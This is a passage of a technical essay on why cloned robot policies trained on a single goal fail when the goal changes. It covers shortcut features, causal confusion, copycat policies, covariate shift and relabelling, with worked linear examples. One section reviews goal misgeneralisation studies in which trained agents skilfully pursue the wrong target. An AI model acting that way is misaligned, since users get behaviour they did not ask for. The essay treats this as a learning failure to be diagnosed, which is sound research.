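| none | 0.96 | 2.12 | 7.88 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.40 | 5.60 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 4.93 | 5.07 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 4.99 | 5.01 |

The background also affects how the robot moves. In the case with one background pixel, switching off a lamp lowers that pixel's brightness from 10 to 0, and the robot goes to 1.0 even though the user still asks for 5. The same weights cause two separate faults, a weak response to the goal and a strong response to the lighting.

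Gradient descent can reach nearly the same split without starting at zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, proves that with a small penalty on squared weights, gradient descent ends close to the solution with the smallest weights wherever it starts. Here, that solution has the ratio 10 : 5 : 1. The split does depend on preprocessing. If the software subtracts each pixel's own average, the constant pixel becomes zero, as the standardised goal did, and w_g returns to 0.96. Image pipelines more often subtract one average per colour channel, which leaves most constant pixels nonzero.

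A policy that takes a goal image is in a better position than the table suggests, because the goal has as many pixels as the observation. But if the user asks for the sink instead of the plate, only some of the goal image's pixels change. The rest still show the same counter, so they act as additional background.

### Which features training favours

In the rail example, a weight grows quickly if its input is large or, for an input that varies, if its values are widely spread. Xing and colleagues calculate that if a linear policy's weights start at zero, the first gradient for each weight is proportional to the covariance between its input and the action. Doubling the distance between two camera positions therefore roughly doubles the gradient for viewpoint. The calculation covers only the first step, and if the data determine a single best linear rule, later steps correct the imbalance.

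In deep networks, a similar preference can survive training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which the paper calls availability. In one experiment, each image showed a circle and a square, and each shape's colour gave a clue to the class. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour was the less reliable clue. Backgrounds cover more pixels than most of the objects a robot handles. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) applies the same idea to robot policies, with an object's shape and pose as the reliable feature and a background texture as the available one.

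Hermann and colleagues found almost no such bias in linear models. It appeared with a single hidden layer of non-linear units and grew with depth. This is compatible with the rail example, where a linear policy depended heavily on the scale of its inputs. With constant inputs, many rules fit equally well, and the scale determines which one the policy learns. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the two features disagreed often enough to determine the best linear rule.

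A feature's simplicity also influences whether a network learns it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Testing it on more images with the original placement would not have revealed this. The network was fully connected, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

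In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined two pictures into one. A handwritten 0 always came with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. To test which half trained networks used, they replaced one half with the same half of another example chosen at random. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the digit but stayed almost the same when they replaced the photograph. On synthetic data, the networks preferred the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones, and neither ensembles nor adversarial training solved the problem. The networks may not ignore the photograph as completely as this suggests. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained on the same data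 do respond to the photograph if one keeps only their strongest components.

How common a feature is also affects how much a network relies on it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples, such as digits where a small patch in the corner gives the right class 95% of the time. They prove that linear networks learn the majority's feature faster. If examples within each group vary, this feature also keeps more influence after training converges. Their experiments with a ResNet-18 are consistent with this. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, raises the possibility that the apparent preference for simple patterns is really a preference for frequent ones, since simple patterns may be more frequent in the data people collect.

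Whether more data help depends on how well the shortcut predicts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a learner that looks for the shortest description of its data. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to write down the rule, L, plus an average number D of extra bits for each of N examples, because the rule's predictions are imperfect. A learner of this kind abandons the shortcut for the robust rule once N exceeds

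N* = (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust)

If the robust rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, the learner switches to it at 10,000 examples. If the shortcut predicts perfectly, as the bowl does, the robust rule saves nothing and the learner never switches. Ignoring the goal is also a perfect shortcut when the dataset contains only one goal.

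Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits and found that real networks changed features in the predicted order. They also warn that with very large datasets, a network may replace the robust rule with a complicated one that relies on details of the training environments, in their case watermarks at the edge of the image.

These preferences depend partly on the optimiser. In two-layer linear networks that start from small weights, gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first and the weaker ones later. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) contrasts this with an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, which learns all patterns at the same speed and so finishes the weak ones first. With this version of Muon, a large background would no longer be learned first, but the network might learn weak spurious patterns that gradient descent would not have reached.

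### Pong without the score

Researchers can't remove a suspected shortcut from most real recordings without changing something else. They can in the video game Pong, because the score occupies its own part of the screen and doesn't affect where a player should move the paddle. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports training one behaviour-cloning policy on the original screens and another on screens with the score masked out. Each policy was then run on both kinds of screen, and the results were averaged over four training runs.

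The policy trained with the score visible played poorly both on the original screens and with the score masked. The policy trained without the score played well on both. The second policy had strictly less information, so a lack of information can't explain why the first failed. The first policy had learned to predict the expert's moves partly from the score, which works on recordings of the expert. But when the policy itself plays, it probably meets combinations of score and ball position that never occurred in those recordings.

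Ordinary validation may not detect the problem. In a modified version of Pong, with the previous action printed in a corner of the screen, the policy's accuracy on held-out expert games did not rise and fall with its score in play.

The Pong test is good evidence that irrelevant pixels can make a cloned policy fail, but it does not test failure on new goals. The policy had no goal input, and its task was the same on both kinds of screen.

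### Colour channels and the random seed

If several visual features identify the target equally well, chance can determine which one the policy uses. In an earlier study by other researchers, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem, as if it had learned "yellow" and not "line". Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this behaviour in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built a simpler maze, in which training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

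The 100 agents in the first experiment trained on the same task and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Most agents were still good at finding their way through the maze.

The proposed explanation is based on how computers store colour images, as separate red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is full brightness in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background using either channel, and nothing in the training task favours one over the other. An agent that relies on only the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it goes to a yellow gem instead, regardless of shape.

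To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. Their choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the choice of colour channel explains much of that preference but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

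Of 512 further agents that had learned to find a white line, only one was competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trains a handful of policies would probably never see such a case.

These agents learned from rewards, not demonstrations, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that the maze may be too simple for the results to carry over to more complex agents. As with the cup and the bowl, though, two inputs predict the target equally well in training, so the data do not determine how much weight each receives. A person looking at the screen would see a single colour and not notice that there are two inputs.

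### Are pixels the cause?

The claim that pixels are why a single-goal policy fails on new goals depends on four premises: images contain irrelevant features that predict the action, training puts weight on those features, this weight makes the policy fail when the goal changes, and a policy without pixel inputs would not fail.

There is strong evidence that images contain irrelevant features, since almost any dataset recorded in one place has some that are constant or correlated. There is also good evidence that training puts weight on these features, although how much depends on the architecture, optimiser, preprocessing and seed.

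Spurious pixel correlations are less closely linked to failure on new goals, because the scene can stay the same when the goal changes. If the user asks for the carrot in the sink in the training kitchen, the tablecloth looks the same and every correlation with it still holds. The policy fails because it responds too little to the goal, and the pixels contribute only by taking up weight that the goal input might otherwise have had. On the rail this contribution was large, since one background pixel moved the destination from 2.1 to 4.4. But the constant term b can also take up that weight. With a standardised goal and no camera, the robot went to 5 on every request.

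A policy can fail on new goals even without pixel input. If the goal never varies in training, the data don't determine how the policy should respond to the goal input, even when it also receives the exact positions of the carrot, the plate, the sink and the gripper.

Cloning can be hard even when the policy receives the exact state instead of images. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) compares ways of turning an expert that knows the full state into a policy that works from images. On all five of its tasks, goal-conditioned clones that received the true state did worse than a method that kept the expert and only estimated its inputs. On the AllegroCube task, such a clone succeeded 0.4% of the time. Larger networks and three times as much training never brought a simple clone above 7%, even though the expert's action was an exact function of the state.

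On the tasks that involve a tray, a policy cloned from images did better than one cloned from the full state. Much of that gap arose because the full-state policy learned slowly. With three times as much training, it reached 83% on one tray task and 37% on another. Although these results don't test single-goal training, they show that a cloned policy can fail for reasons unrelated to irrelevant pixels, so failure alone is not evidence that pixels were the cause.

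### What images add

Images make the problem worse in at least two ways. One is that they contain so many predictors. An image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours consists of 49,152 numbers, while fifty demonstrations of at most 100 steps give at most 5,000 frames. A linear policy on raw pixels would have at least 44,152 independent ways to change its weights without changing any prediction on the training data, even if nothing in the scene were correlated with anything else. The exact positions of a few objects make up perhaps a dozen numbers, and 5,000 frames can determine their weights unless some positions never vary or always vary together.

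The formulas in Dai and colleagues' paper support the conclusion that the amount of data a policy needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs, not exponentially as the paper argues. For d independent inputs of equal variance, the expected squared error summed over all d weights is proportional to d/N, where N is the number of samples. Going from twelve inputs to 49,152 would therefore require about 4,000 times as much data for the same total error. Convolutional networks reduce this increase by using the same weights all over the image.

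Exact positions have an advantage partly because a person chose which ones to include. By listing the carrot and the plate but not the sponge, that person separated u from v by hand, which an image policy has to learn to do. If the list included the bowl's position, a policy that received it could confuse the cup with the bowl, just as an image policy can.

An image policy also has to learn an encoder that extracts features from the pixels, and single-goal training does not push the encoder to extract features that only other goals require. If the carrot always goes on the plate, the encoder can discard the sink's position without increasing the training loss. Two images that differ only in where the sink is would then produce the same features, so later layers could not steer the arm to the sink, however well they used the goal input.

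Some experiments suggest that encoders do lose information in this way. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. It found signs that when the digits alone were enough for the task, training also erased features of the photographs that the network had by chance before training. The researchers who ran the Pong test mapped where a cloned policy's encoder was most active in the driving game Enduro. It responded to a small area around the player's car and to the scoreboard, but not to the approaching cars.

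In *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning* (2017), Devin, Abbeel and colleagues trained a robot policy from raw pixels to pour from a bottle into one brown mug, after training its early layers to detect that mug in 2,000 labelled images. The policy could also pour into a different brown mug, but it did not respond to mugs of other colours. They observe that the features of such a policy have "no incentive to be semantically meaningful and general". They used a form of reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning applies to cloning, whose loss rewards only features that help to predict the recorded actions.

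If someone later adds demonstrations of a second goal, a policy that works from exact positions already has the sink's coordinates among its inputs and only needs to learn how to use them. An image policy whose encoder has discarded information about the sink must first learn to detect it.

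## Telling this failure apart from similar ones

A robot that carries the carrot to the plate when the user asked for the sink may have trained on only one goal, but other faults can look similar. Cloned policies can copy their own past actions or drift into states that no demonstration covered. A policy trained on relabelled data can learn actions that reached a goal only by luck. Agents trained by reward rather than demonstrations sometimes pursue the wrong target competently. Adding goals to the dataset would help with only some of these faults, so the cause has to be identified first.

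### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with an example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first fails because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off until someone brakes.

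A policy that relies on the sponge beside the plate fails only after someone moves the sponge, whereas a policy that relies on the brake light fails as soon as it starts driving, because its own actions now control the light.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues cloned experts on MountainCar (a toy task of driving a car up a hill), a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit in a corner of the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, or the digit was left out. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations, and all the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the digit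 had a lower validation loss but also a lower score.

Their remedy is to search for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. If the input consists of n separate factors, each of which either matters or doesn't, there are 2ⁿ possible answers. A single network learns a policy for every answer at once. During training, a random mask G of zeros and ones switches some factors off, and the network receives both the masked input and the mask:

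π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The researchers then choose a mask by intervening. They either run the policies and compare total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in states where the policies' actions differ most from mask to mask. The compressed Pong screen has 30 factors, which gives about a billion possible masks. That is too many to try, so a linear model estimates each factor's contribution separately.

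On MountainCar and the hopping robot, running policies for a few tens of episodes recovered most of the lost reward. This also worked in the Atari games, where expert queries did not. The method depends on having separate factors. Mixing MountainCar's inputs with a random rotation lowered the score after expert queries from −140 to −165.

These policies had no goal input, and their task never changed. They failed because they relied on an input that predicted the action too well, and removing that input helped. Removing a goal input that never varies would not make a policy work on new goals. The search over masks would not reveal this failure either if every trial used the training goal, because policies with and without the goal input could earn the same reward.

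### Copying the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat the previous action. They consider it the most common form of causal confusion, and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its inputs, often from just two consecutive frames. For example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, and then accelerates. In a clip of 100 frames, a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, but on the road it never sets off. As at the junction in the corridor, the most important decision makes up a tiny share of the loss.

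The researchers cloned experts controlling six simulated robots, hiding the velocities so that the policies needed two consecutive observations. They then trained another network to predict each action from the previous nine. For the humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.693 on the expert's actions and 0.018 on the clone's. The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks, and the clones with the largest increase in predictability over the expert tended to earn the least reward. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

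Even so, the second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, so a policy can benefit from its history and still copy its previous action too much. The researchers' remedy trains the encoder to prevent an opposing network from predicting the previous action from the encoder's output, beyond what the current action already reveals. This raised the hopping robot's reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert, but the improvement in image-based tasks was not significant.

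Removing the input that a policy copies may only lead it to use another input as a shortcut. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone-flight policy copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Some policies that get worse when given a history are not copying from it. *MOON* (2026) studies robots that follow spoken or written directions through buildings, where remembered images can keep a robot on a wrong course. Most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced those images with copies of the current one or with noise, neither of which contains past information to copy.

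A copycat policy can pass every test on the expert's recordings because its fault appears only when it acts. A single-goal policy, however, can fail on a recorded frame when the goal is changed. For example, if the frame shows the carrot in the air and the goal is changed from plate to sink, the policy's next action may be wrong.

### The dispute over covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, deny that causality is the trouble in these experiments. A confounder is a common cause of two things, here the policy's input and the expert's action, and it does lasting damage only if it stays hidden. De Haan and colleagues name the previous state and action as the confounder, but their policies could observe everything relevant. Setting the state by hand would then lead to the same expert actions as observing it:

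p(a | do(s)) = p(a | s)

In that case, cloning recovers the expert's behaviour if it has unlimited data covering every state and a network able to represent the expert. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame failures on limited data or an unsuitable network. The policy's errors change its next inputs, and this feedback causes covariate shift. If a policy errs at a rate ε on the expert's states, the expected number of wrong actions over T steps can grow as T²ε, whereas without feedback it would be Tε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the policy could take up to 10 wrong actions on average instead of 0.1.

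They also found that plain cloning did well on many of the usual benchmarks. On MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6, their clone scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it. For a walking robot, including the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, although the spread between runs was larger than the drop. Their tables include no image-based tasks, so the Pong result remains unexplained. But de Haan and colleagues found that more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap, as would be expected if a shortage of data caused it.

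The picture changes when the expert knows something that the policy does not. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, use a game with five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. Suppose the expert knows which one and pulls it 90% of the time. The learner has to find out from feedback that is wrong 20% of the time. It tries the first lever and the feedback is negative. If it treats its own pull as a guess, the probability that the first lever is correct is

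0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

A cloned policy has trained only on histories in which the expert pulled the levers, so it treats the pull as evidence. The expert pulls the first lever with probability 0.9 if it is correct and 0.025 if another one is. The probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

Each further pull of that lever makes it nine times as likely relative to any other lever, even when the feedback is negative. In simulations by Swamy and colleagues, clones that got stuck were still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls. The researchers also trained robots to run at a speed that only the expert knew. Adding a history of past observations and actions made cloned policies worse, but did not cause a similar decline in policies trained with DAgger, where the expert labels the states that the learner reaches.

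The lever game still involves feedback. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example with only one decision, and so no feedback. A robot can take a sheltered route, which works three times in four, or an exposed one, which works only without wind. During the demonstrations, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good and the expert takes whichever it is facing. The imitator can't tell which way it is facing, but it has a compass, which the wind deflects.

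The compass predicts the expert's choice fairly well, so the clone follows it and succeeds 69% of the time. If the wind later blows three quarters of the time, the clone's success rate falls to 40%, while the expert's is 58%. A clone without the compass always takes the sheltered route and succeeds 75% of the time. Every combination of observations occurs in training, and Tagor and colleagues prove that no reweighting of the examples would stop the clone with the compass from following it.

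They also show that choosing the right inputs does not eliminate covariate shift. In simulated mazes, they gave a clone only inputs their causal analysis allowed. It reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate on routes of about 300 steps and 71.2% on routes of about 700. With a humanoid robot on routes of more than 1,000 steps, it reached 30.8%.

Both sides are therefore right about different cases. Spencer and colleagues' account fits experiments in which the policy observes everything the expert used, and they accept that a hidden cause could make cloning fail even with unlimited data. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, treat the danger as the same under either name. They study a small network that learns from an operator's takeovers to correct a large robot policy. They prove that if the small network receives the large policy's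 action as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. This holds for any training set, so they call it a shortcut that no amount of data removes. They argue that the correction fails in practice because a small network cannot learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few takeovers.

Single-goal failure occurs because the dataset covers only one goal. It does not require a hidden cause, because the policy receives the goal, or feedback from earlier actions, because the policy's first action can be wrong. Reweighting is a standard correction for covariate shift, but reweighting plate demonstrations cannot produce a demonstration for the sink.

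### Capable agents with the wrong target

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned by reinforcement, from the screen's pixels and a reward, with no demonstrations to clone. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still played skilfully but pursued the wrong target, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

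Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in 2% of levels missed the coin much less often, and more such levels helped further. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so it still influenced them somewhat.

Variety within a narrow range helped less. In a maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner. The agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

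A test can show that an agent has the wrong target without showing which target it has. The CoinRun agents might have learned to go right or to go to the wall behind the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made it possible to pass through that wall, the agents kept going right in all 114 trials in which they reached it. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different targets.

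The 2% figure may not apply to cloning, because an agent that runs past a coin can lose its reward and learn from that, while a clone learns only from states that the expert visited. The CoinRun agent also has no separate goal input. It sees the coin only as part of the image, and it fails because it picked out the wrong feature of the scene. A single-goal clone has a goal input, but that input never changed during training, so the clone could learn to predict the expert's actions without using it.

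In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the term to any kind of learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered. This task involved no reinforcement. The number of unknowns should have determined how many questions the model asked, but it was the same in every example, as the goal is in a single-goal dataset.

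Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires that the system could do the intended task, meaning that a little extra training would be enough. Suppose a clone skilfully carries the carrot to the plate when the user asks for the sink. If a few sink demonstrations would correct it, this is goal misgeneralisation as well as single-goal failure. If its encoder has discarded the sink's position, the clone lacks the capability and the definition does not apply.

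### Relabelling that rewards luck

Hindsight relabelling can lower performance even when the policy uses its goal input and there are no spurious correlations. Suppose a robot tosses carrots. A toss to the left lands on the plate 80% of the time and in the sink 20%, and a toss to the right does the reverse. An expert receives 100 requests for each target and always tosses in the better direction, so it succeeds 80% of the time. Relabelling replaces each requested target with the place where the carrot landed. On average, 100 carrots land on the plate, 80 from tosses to the left and 20 from tosses to the right that missed the sink.

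A clone that matches these proportions tosses to the right in 20% of the plate requests. Its success rate is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

More recordings would only make the proportions more exact. The original requests determined the toss completely, so they carried one bit of information about it, while the relabelled goals carry 0.28 bits.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that this kind of training amounts to two steps. The first averages the expert's behaviour over all the goals it was pursuing in a given state, which gives a mixed policy β. The second reweights each action by how likely it is to lead to the goal:

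π(a | o, g) ∝ p(g | o, a) · β(a | o)

The reweighting never does worse than the mixture, but the averaging can lose more performance than the reweighting recovers. In one example with one state and two tasks, the resulting policy is about 13% worse than the policies that collected the data. In some environments, repeating the whole procedure provably makes the policy worse every time. Larger networks don't help, because the problem comes from the distribution of the training data.

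Averaging does harm when goals require different actions in similar states. It has no effect when the goals lead through separate states, and it can help by reducing noise when they call for similar actions. Eysenbach and colleagues' problem does not arise with only one commanded goal, because there is nothing to average. Its symptoms also differ from those of single-goal failure. The carrot-tossing clone responds to its goal in the right direction but too weakly, and it falls short on goals it was trained on. Here, always taking the most probable action would restore the 80%.

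### One change at a time

Langosco and colleagues illustrate their definition with a policy that has learned to cross a small grid from one fixed start to one fixed goal. A policy with the wrong target goes to the old location when only the goal moves, while a policy that has memorised one route gets stuck when only the start moves. Changing the goal and start separately also distinguishes these failures in a cloned robot policy that does well under its training conditions. The first two rows of the table cover policies that do poorly even under those conditions.

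| What changes | What the policy does | What this indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Predicts held-out expert actions well but fails when it acts | Covariate shift driven by feedback, or copying if its actions are more predictable from its past than the expert's |
| Nothing | Responds to each goal but reaches it less often than the expert did, after relabelling | Suboptimal relabelling |
| Only the goal, to an unseen one | Takes the same action as before | The policy ignores the goal |
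| Only the goal, to an unseen one | Takes a different action that suits neither goal | The data left the response to the goal undetermined |
| Only the background | Takes a different action | A shortcut through irrelevant pixels |
| Only the start: the arm begins elsewhere | Gets stuck or wanders | Demonstrations that cover too few states |
| Only the start: the plate has moved | Skilfully puts the carrot where the plate used to be | Goal misgeneralisation |
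| Only the pairing of a familiar state and goal | Fails, although it reads the goal and manages both in familiar pairs | Inability to combine parts of different trajectories |

The goal test needs a frame in which the two goals require different actions. With the arm at rest, the right action is to reach for the carrot whether it should go on the plate or in the sink, so an unchanged action doesn't show that the policy is ignoring the goal. The pairing test can also be misread. If the policy takes the same action whatever the goal, it is ignoring the goal, and methods for combining trajectories address a different fault.

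It is hard to change only the background when a policy takes a goal image. A new tablecloth on the counter won't match the goal image, and the policy may react to the mismatch. Putting the new tablecloth in the goal image too avoids the mismatch but changes the goal input. Running both versions helps, since a policy that relies only on task-relevant factors should pass both.

Changing the goal and the background together can hide both faults. The rail robot with one background pixel goes to 4.4 when the user asks for 2, because it responds too little to the goal. If the lamp also dims, lowering the pixel's brightness from 10 to 3.9, the two errors cancel out and the robot goes to 2.0, so it would pass a test in a new room with a new goal.

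### When two diagnoses fit

Sometimes a policy fails both the goal test and the background test, which means it responds too little to the goal and relies on irrelevant pixels. The tests don't show whether the pixels weakened the response to the goal. Two versions of the rail robot illustrate this difficulty. Both have one background pixel and start training with all weights at zero, but one receives the goal in centimetres and the other a standardised goal.

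| Test | Goal in centimetres | Standardised goal |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for 2 instead of 5 | Goes to 4.4 | Goes to 5 |
| The lamp goes off and the goal stays at 5 | Goes to 1.0 | Goes to 0.05 |
| Retrained without the pixel, and the user asks for 2 | Goes to 2.1 | Goes to 5 |

Both robots fail the first two tests badly, so anyone who saw only those results would probably give them the same diagnosis. Retraining without the pixel distinguishes them, because it almost eliminates the first robot's failure on new goals but removes only the second robot's sensitivity to the lamp. The second robot still needs demonstrations of a second goal, because its goal input was zero in every demonstration.

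## What changes when demonstrations cover more goals

A second goal gives the training loss a reason to constrain the goal input. Take the robot on the rail, whose policy also receives one background pixel with a constant brightness of 10. If the expert adds demonstrations with a goal of 2 to those with a goal of 5, a policy fits all the data only if

10w_p + 5w_g + b = 5 and 10w_p + 2w_g + b = 2

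Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w_g = 1, which is the expert's own weight. Gradient descent from zero ends with w_p and b at zero. Adding one goal to the demonstrations is therefore enough to make the robot go to 8 when a user asks for 8, and to stop changes in the lighting from affecting where it goes.

Adding demonstrations of a second goal does not fix the policy if the lighting changes along with the goal. Suppose the lamp is dimmer during the new demonstrations, so the brightness is 10 whenever the goal is 5 and 4 whenever the goal is 2. The second equation becomes 4w_p + 2w_g + b = 2, and the data no longer determine w_g. Gradient descent from zero now converges to w_p = 0.4 and w_g = 0.2.

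| Training demonstrations | w_g | Destination when the user asks for 2 at brightness 10 | Destination when the user asks for 8 at brightness 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 5, brightness 10 | 0.20 | 4.40 | 5.60 |
| Goals 5 and 2, brightness always 10 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Goal 5 at brightness 10, goal 2 at brightness 4 | 0.20 | 4.40 | 5.60 |
| The same, plus goal 3 at both brightnesses | 1 | 2 | 8 |

When each goal is always demonstrated under its own lighting, the robot behaves almost exactly as it did after training on one goal. Adding demonstrations of a third goal under both lights breaks this correlation. A neural network may not extrapolate from two goals as a linear policy does, but its training data must also vary the goal and contain something that separates the goal from the scenery.

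### How closely scenes and goals go together

In large robot datasets, the task is often correlated with the background, because different laboratories record different tasks in different rooms. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of more than a million recordings. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks.

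To measure the tie between task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction, and task-irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint, they use a normalised mutual information:

Ī(u;v) = 2·I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v))

It is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with no goals or viewpoints in common, and with goal and viewpoint independent within each, I(u;v) is one bit. The entropy H(u) consists of one bit for the choice of sub-dataset plus the average entropy within the two, and the same goes for H(v). Substituting these gives

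Ī(u;v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂)

C is the total diversity within the sub-datasets. When each sub-dataset has one goal and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. When each has five equally common goals and five viewpoints, C is about 9.3 and the correlation drops to 0.30.

The drop comes entirely from the denominator. However varied each sub-dataset becomes, the viewpoint still indicates which half of the goals to expect, which is one bit of information. C also treats goals and viewpoints the same, although they affect the role of the goal input differently. Given the viewpoint, the remaining uncertainty about the goal is (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, which is 2.3 bits with five goals per sub-dataset and zero with one goal, regardless of the number of viewpoints.

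Only overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the shared bit. Let K be the total probability that the sub-datasets give to goals and viewpoints they have in common, which ranges from 0 to 4. Xing and colleagues derive the bound

Ī(u;v) ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K)

With complete overlap, K is 4 and the bound is zero. But the bound doesn't hold in general. Suppose two laboratories both use the same two objects and the same two cameras. One uses the first object in 90% of its recordings and the first camera in 90%, and the other uses the second object and the second camera just as often. K is still 4, but object and camera have a correlation of 0.32 in the pooled data. The proof drops some terms that vanish only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Collecting a few recordings of every combination therefore doesn't make the factors independent.

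### More bowl positions and more camera angles

Xing and colleagues tested the theory with ten simulated tasks from LIBERO in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, for example in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names the place. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and its own range of camera angles, and trained on both. They then swapped the angles, so that a policy saw the positions of one sub-dataset from the viewpoint of the other. People watched videos of the trials and gave a score of 1 if the robot clearly attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, 0 if it attempted the right task, and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous.

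The study trained three policies. Diffusion Policy takes images but no instruction. MiniVLA and π0 are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that map camera images and a written instruction to actions. π0 had already been trained on a large collection of robot data.

Widening each range of camera angles or moving the two ranges closer together made all three policies rely less on the viewpoint as a shortcut. In some settings, success on the swapped combinations rose from zero. The policies usually stopped using the shortcut before they could do the right task, so a policy with a success rate of zero may no longer be using the viewpoint.

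Raising the number of bowl positions from one to five per sub-dataset helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to Diffusion Policy not receiving an instruction. This is plausible, even though the instruction adds no information when the scene has only one bowl, since the image already shows where to reach. The instruction may be an easier cue to learn than a small bowl, which would make the VLAs less likely to rely on the viewpoint.

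This is close to an experiment on the number of training goals, but all ten tasks end with a bowl on the red plate, and the researchers varied the starting positions and instructions instead. They also recorded 200 demonstrations for each task, so policies trained on more positions had more data.

In a further test, extra variety in viewpoint made MiniVLA generalise worse. It had some success on swapped combinations of task and viewpoint when trained with two viewpoints, one for each group of five tasks, but none when trained with ten, one for each task. Identifying the task takes 3.3 bits of information, and the viewpoint gives one of them when there are two viewpoints and all of them when there are ten. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on shortcuts in VLAs, makes the general point that more data reduce shortcuts only if they add the relevant variation.

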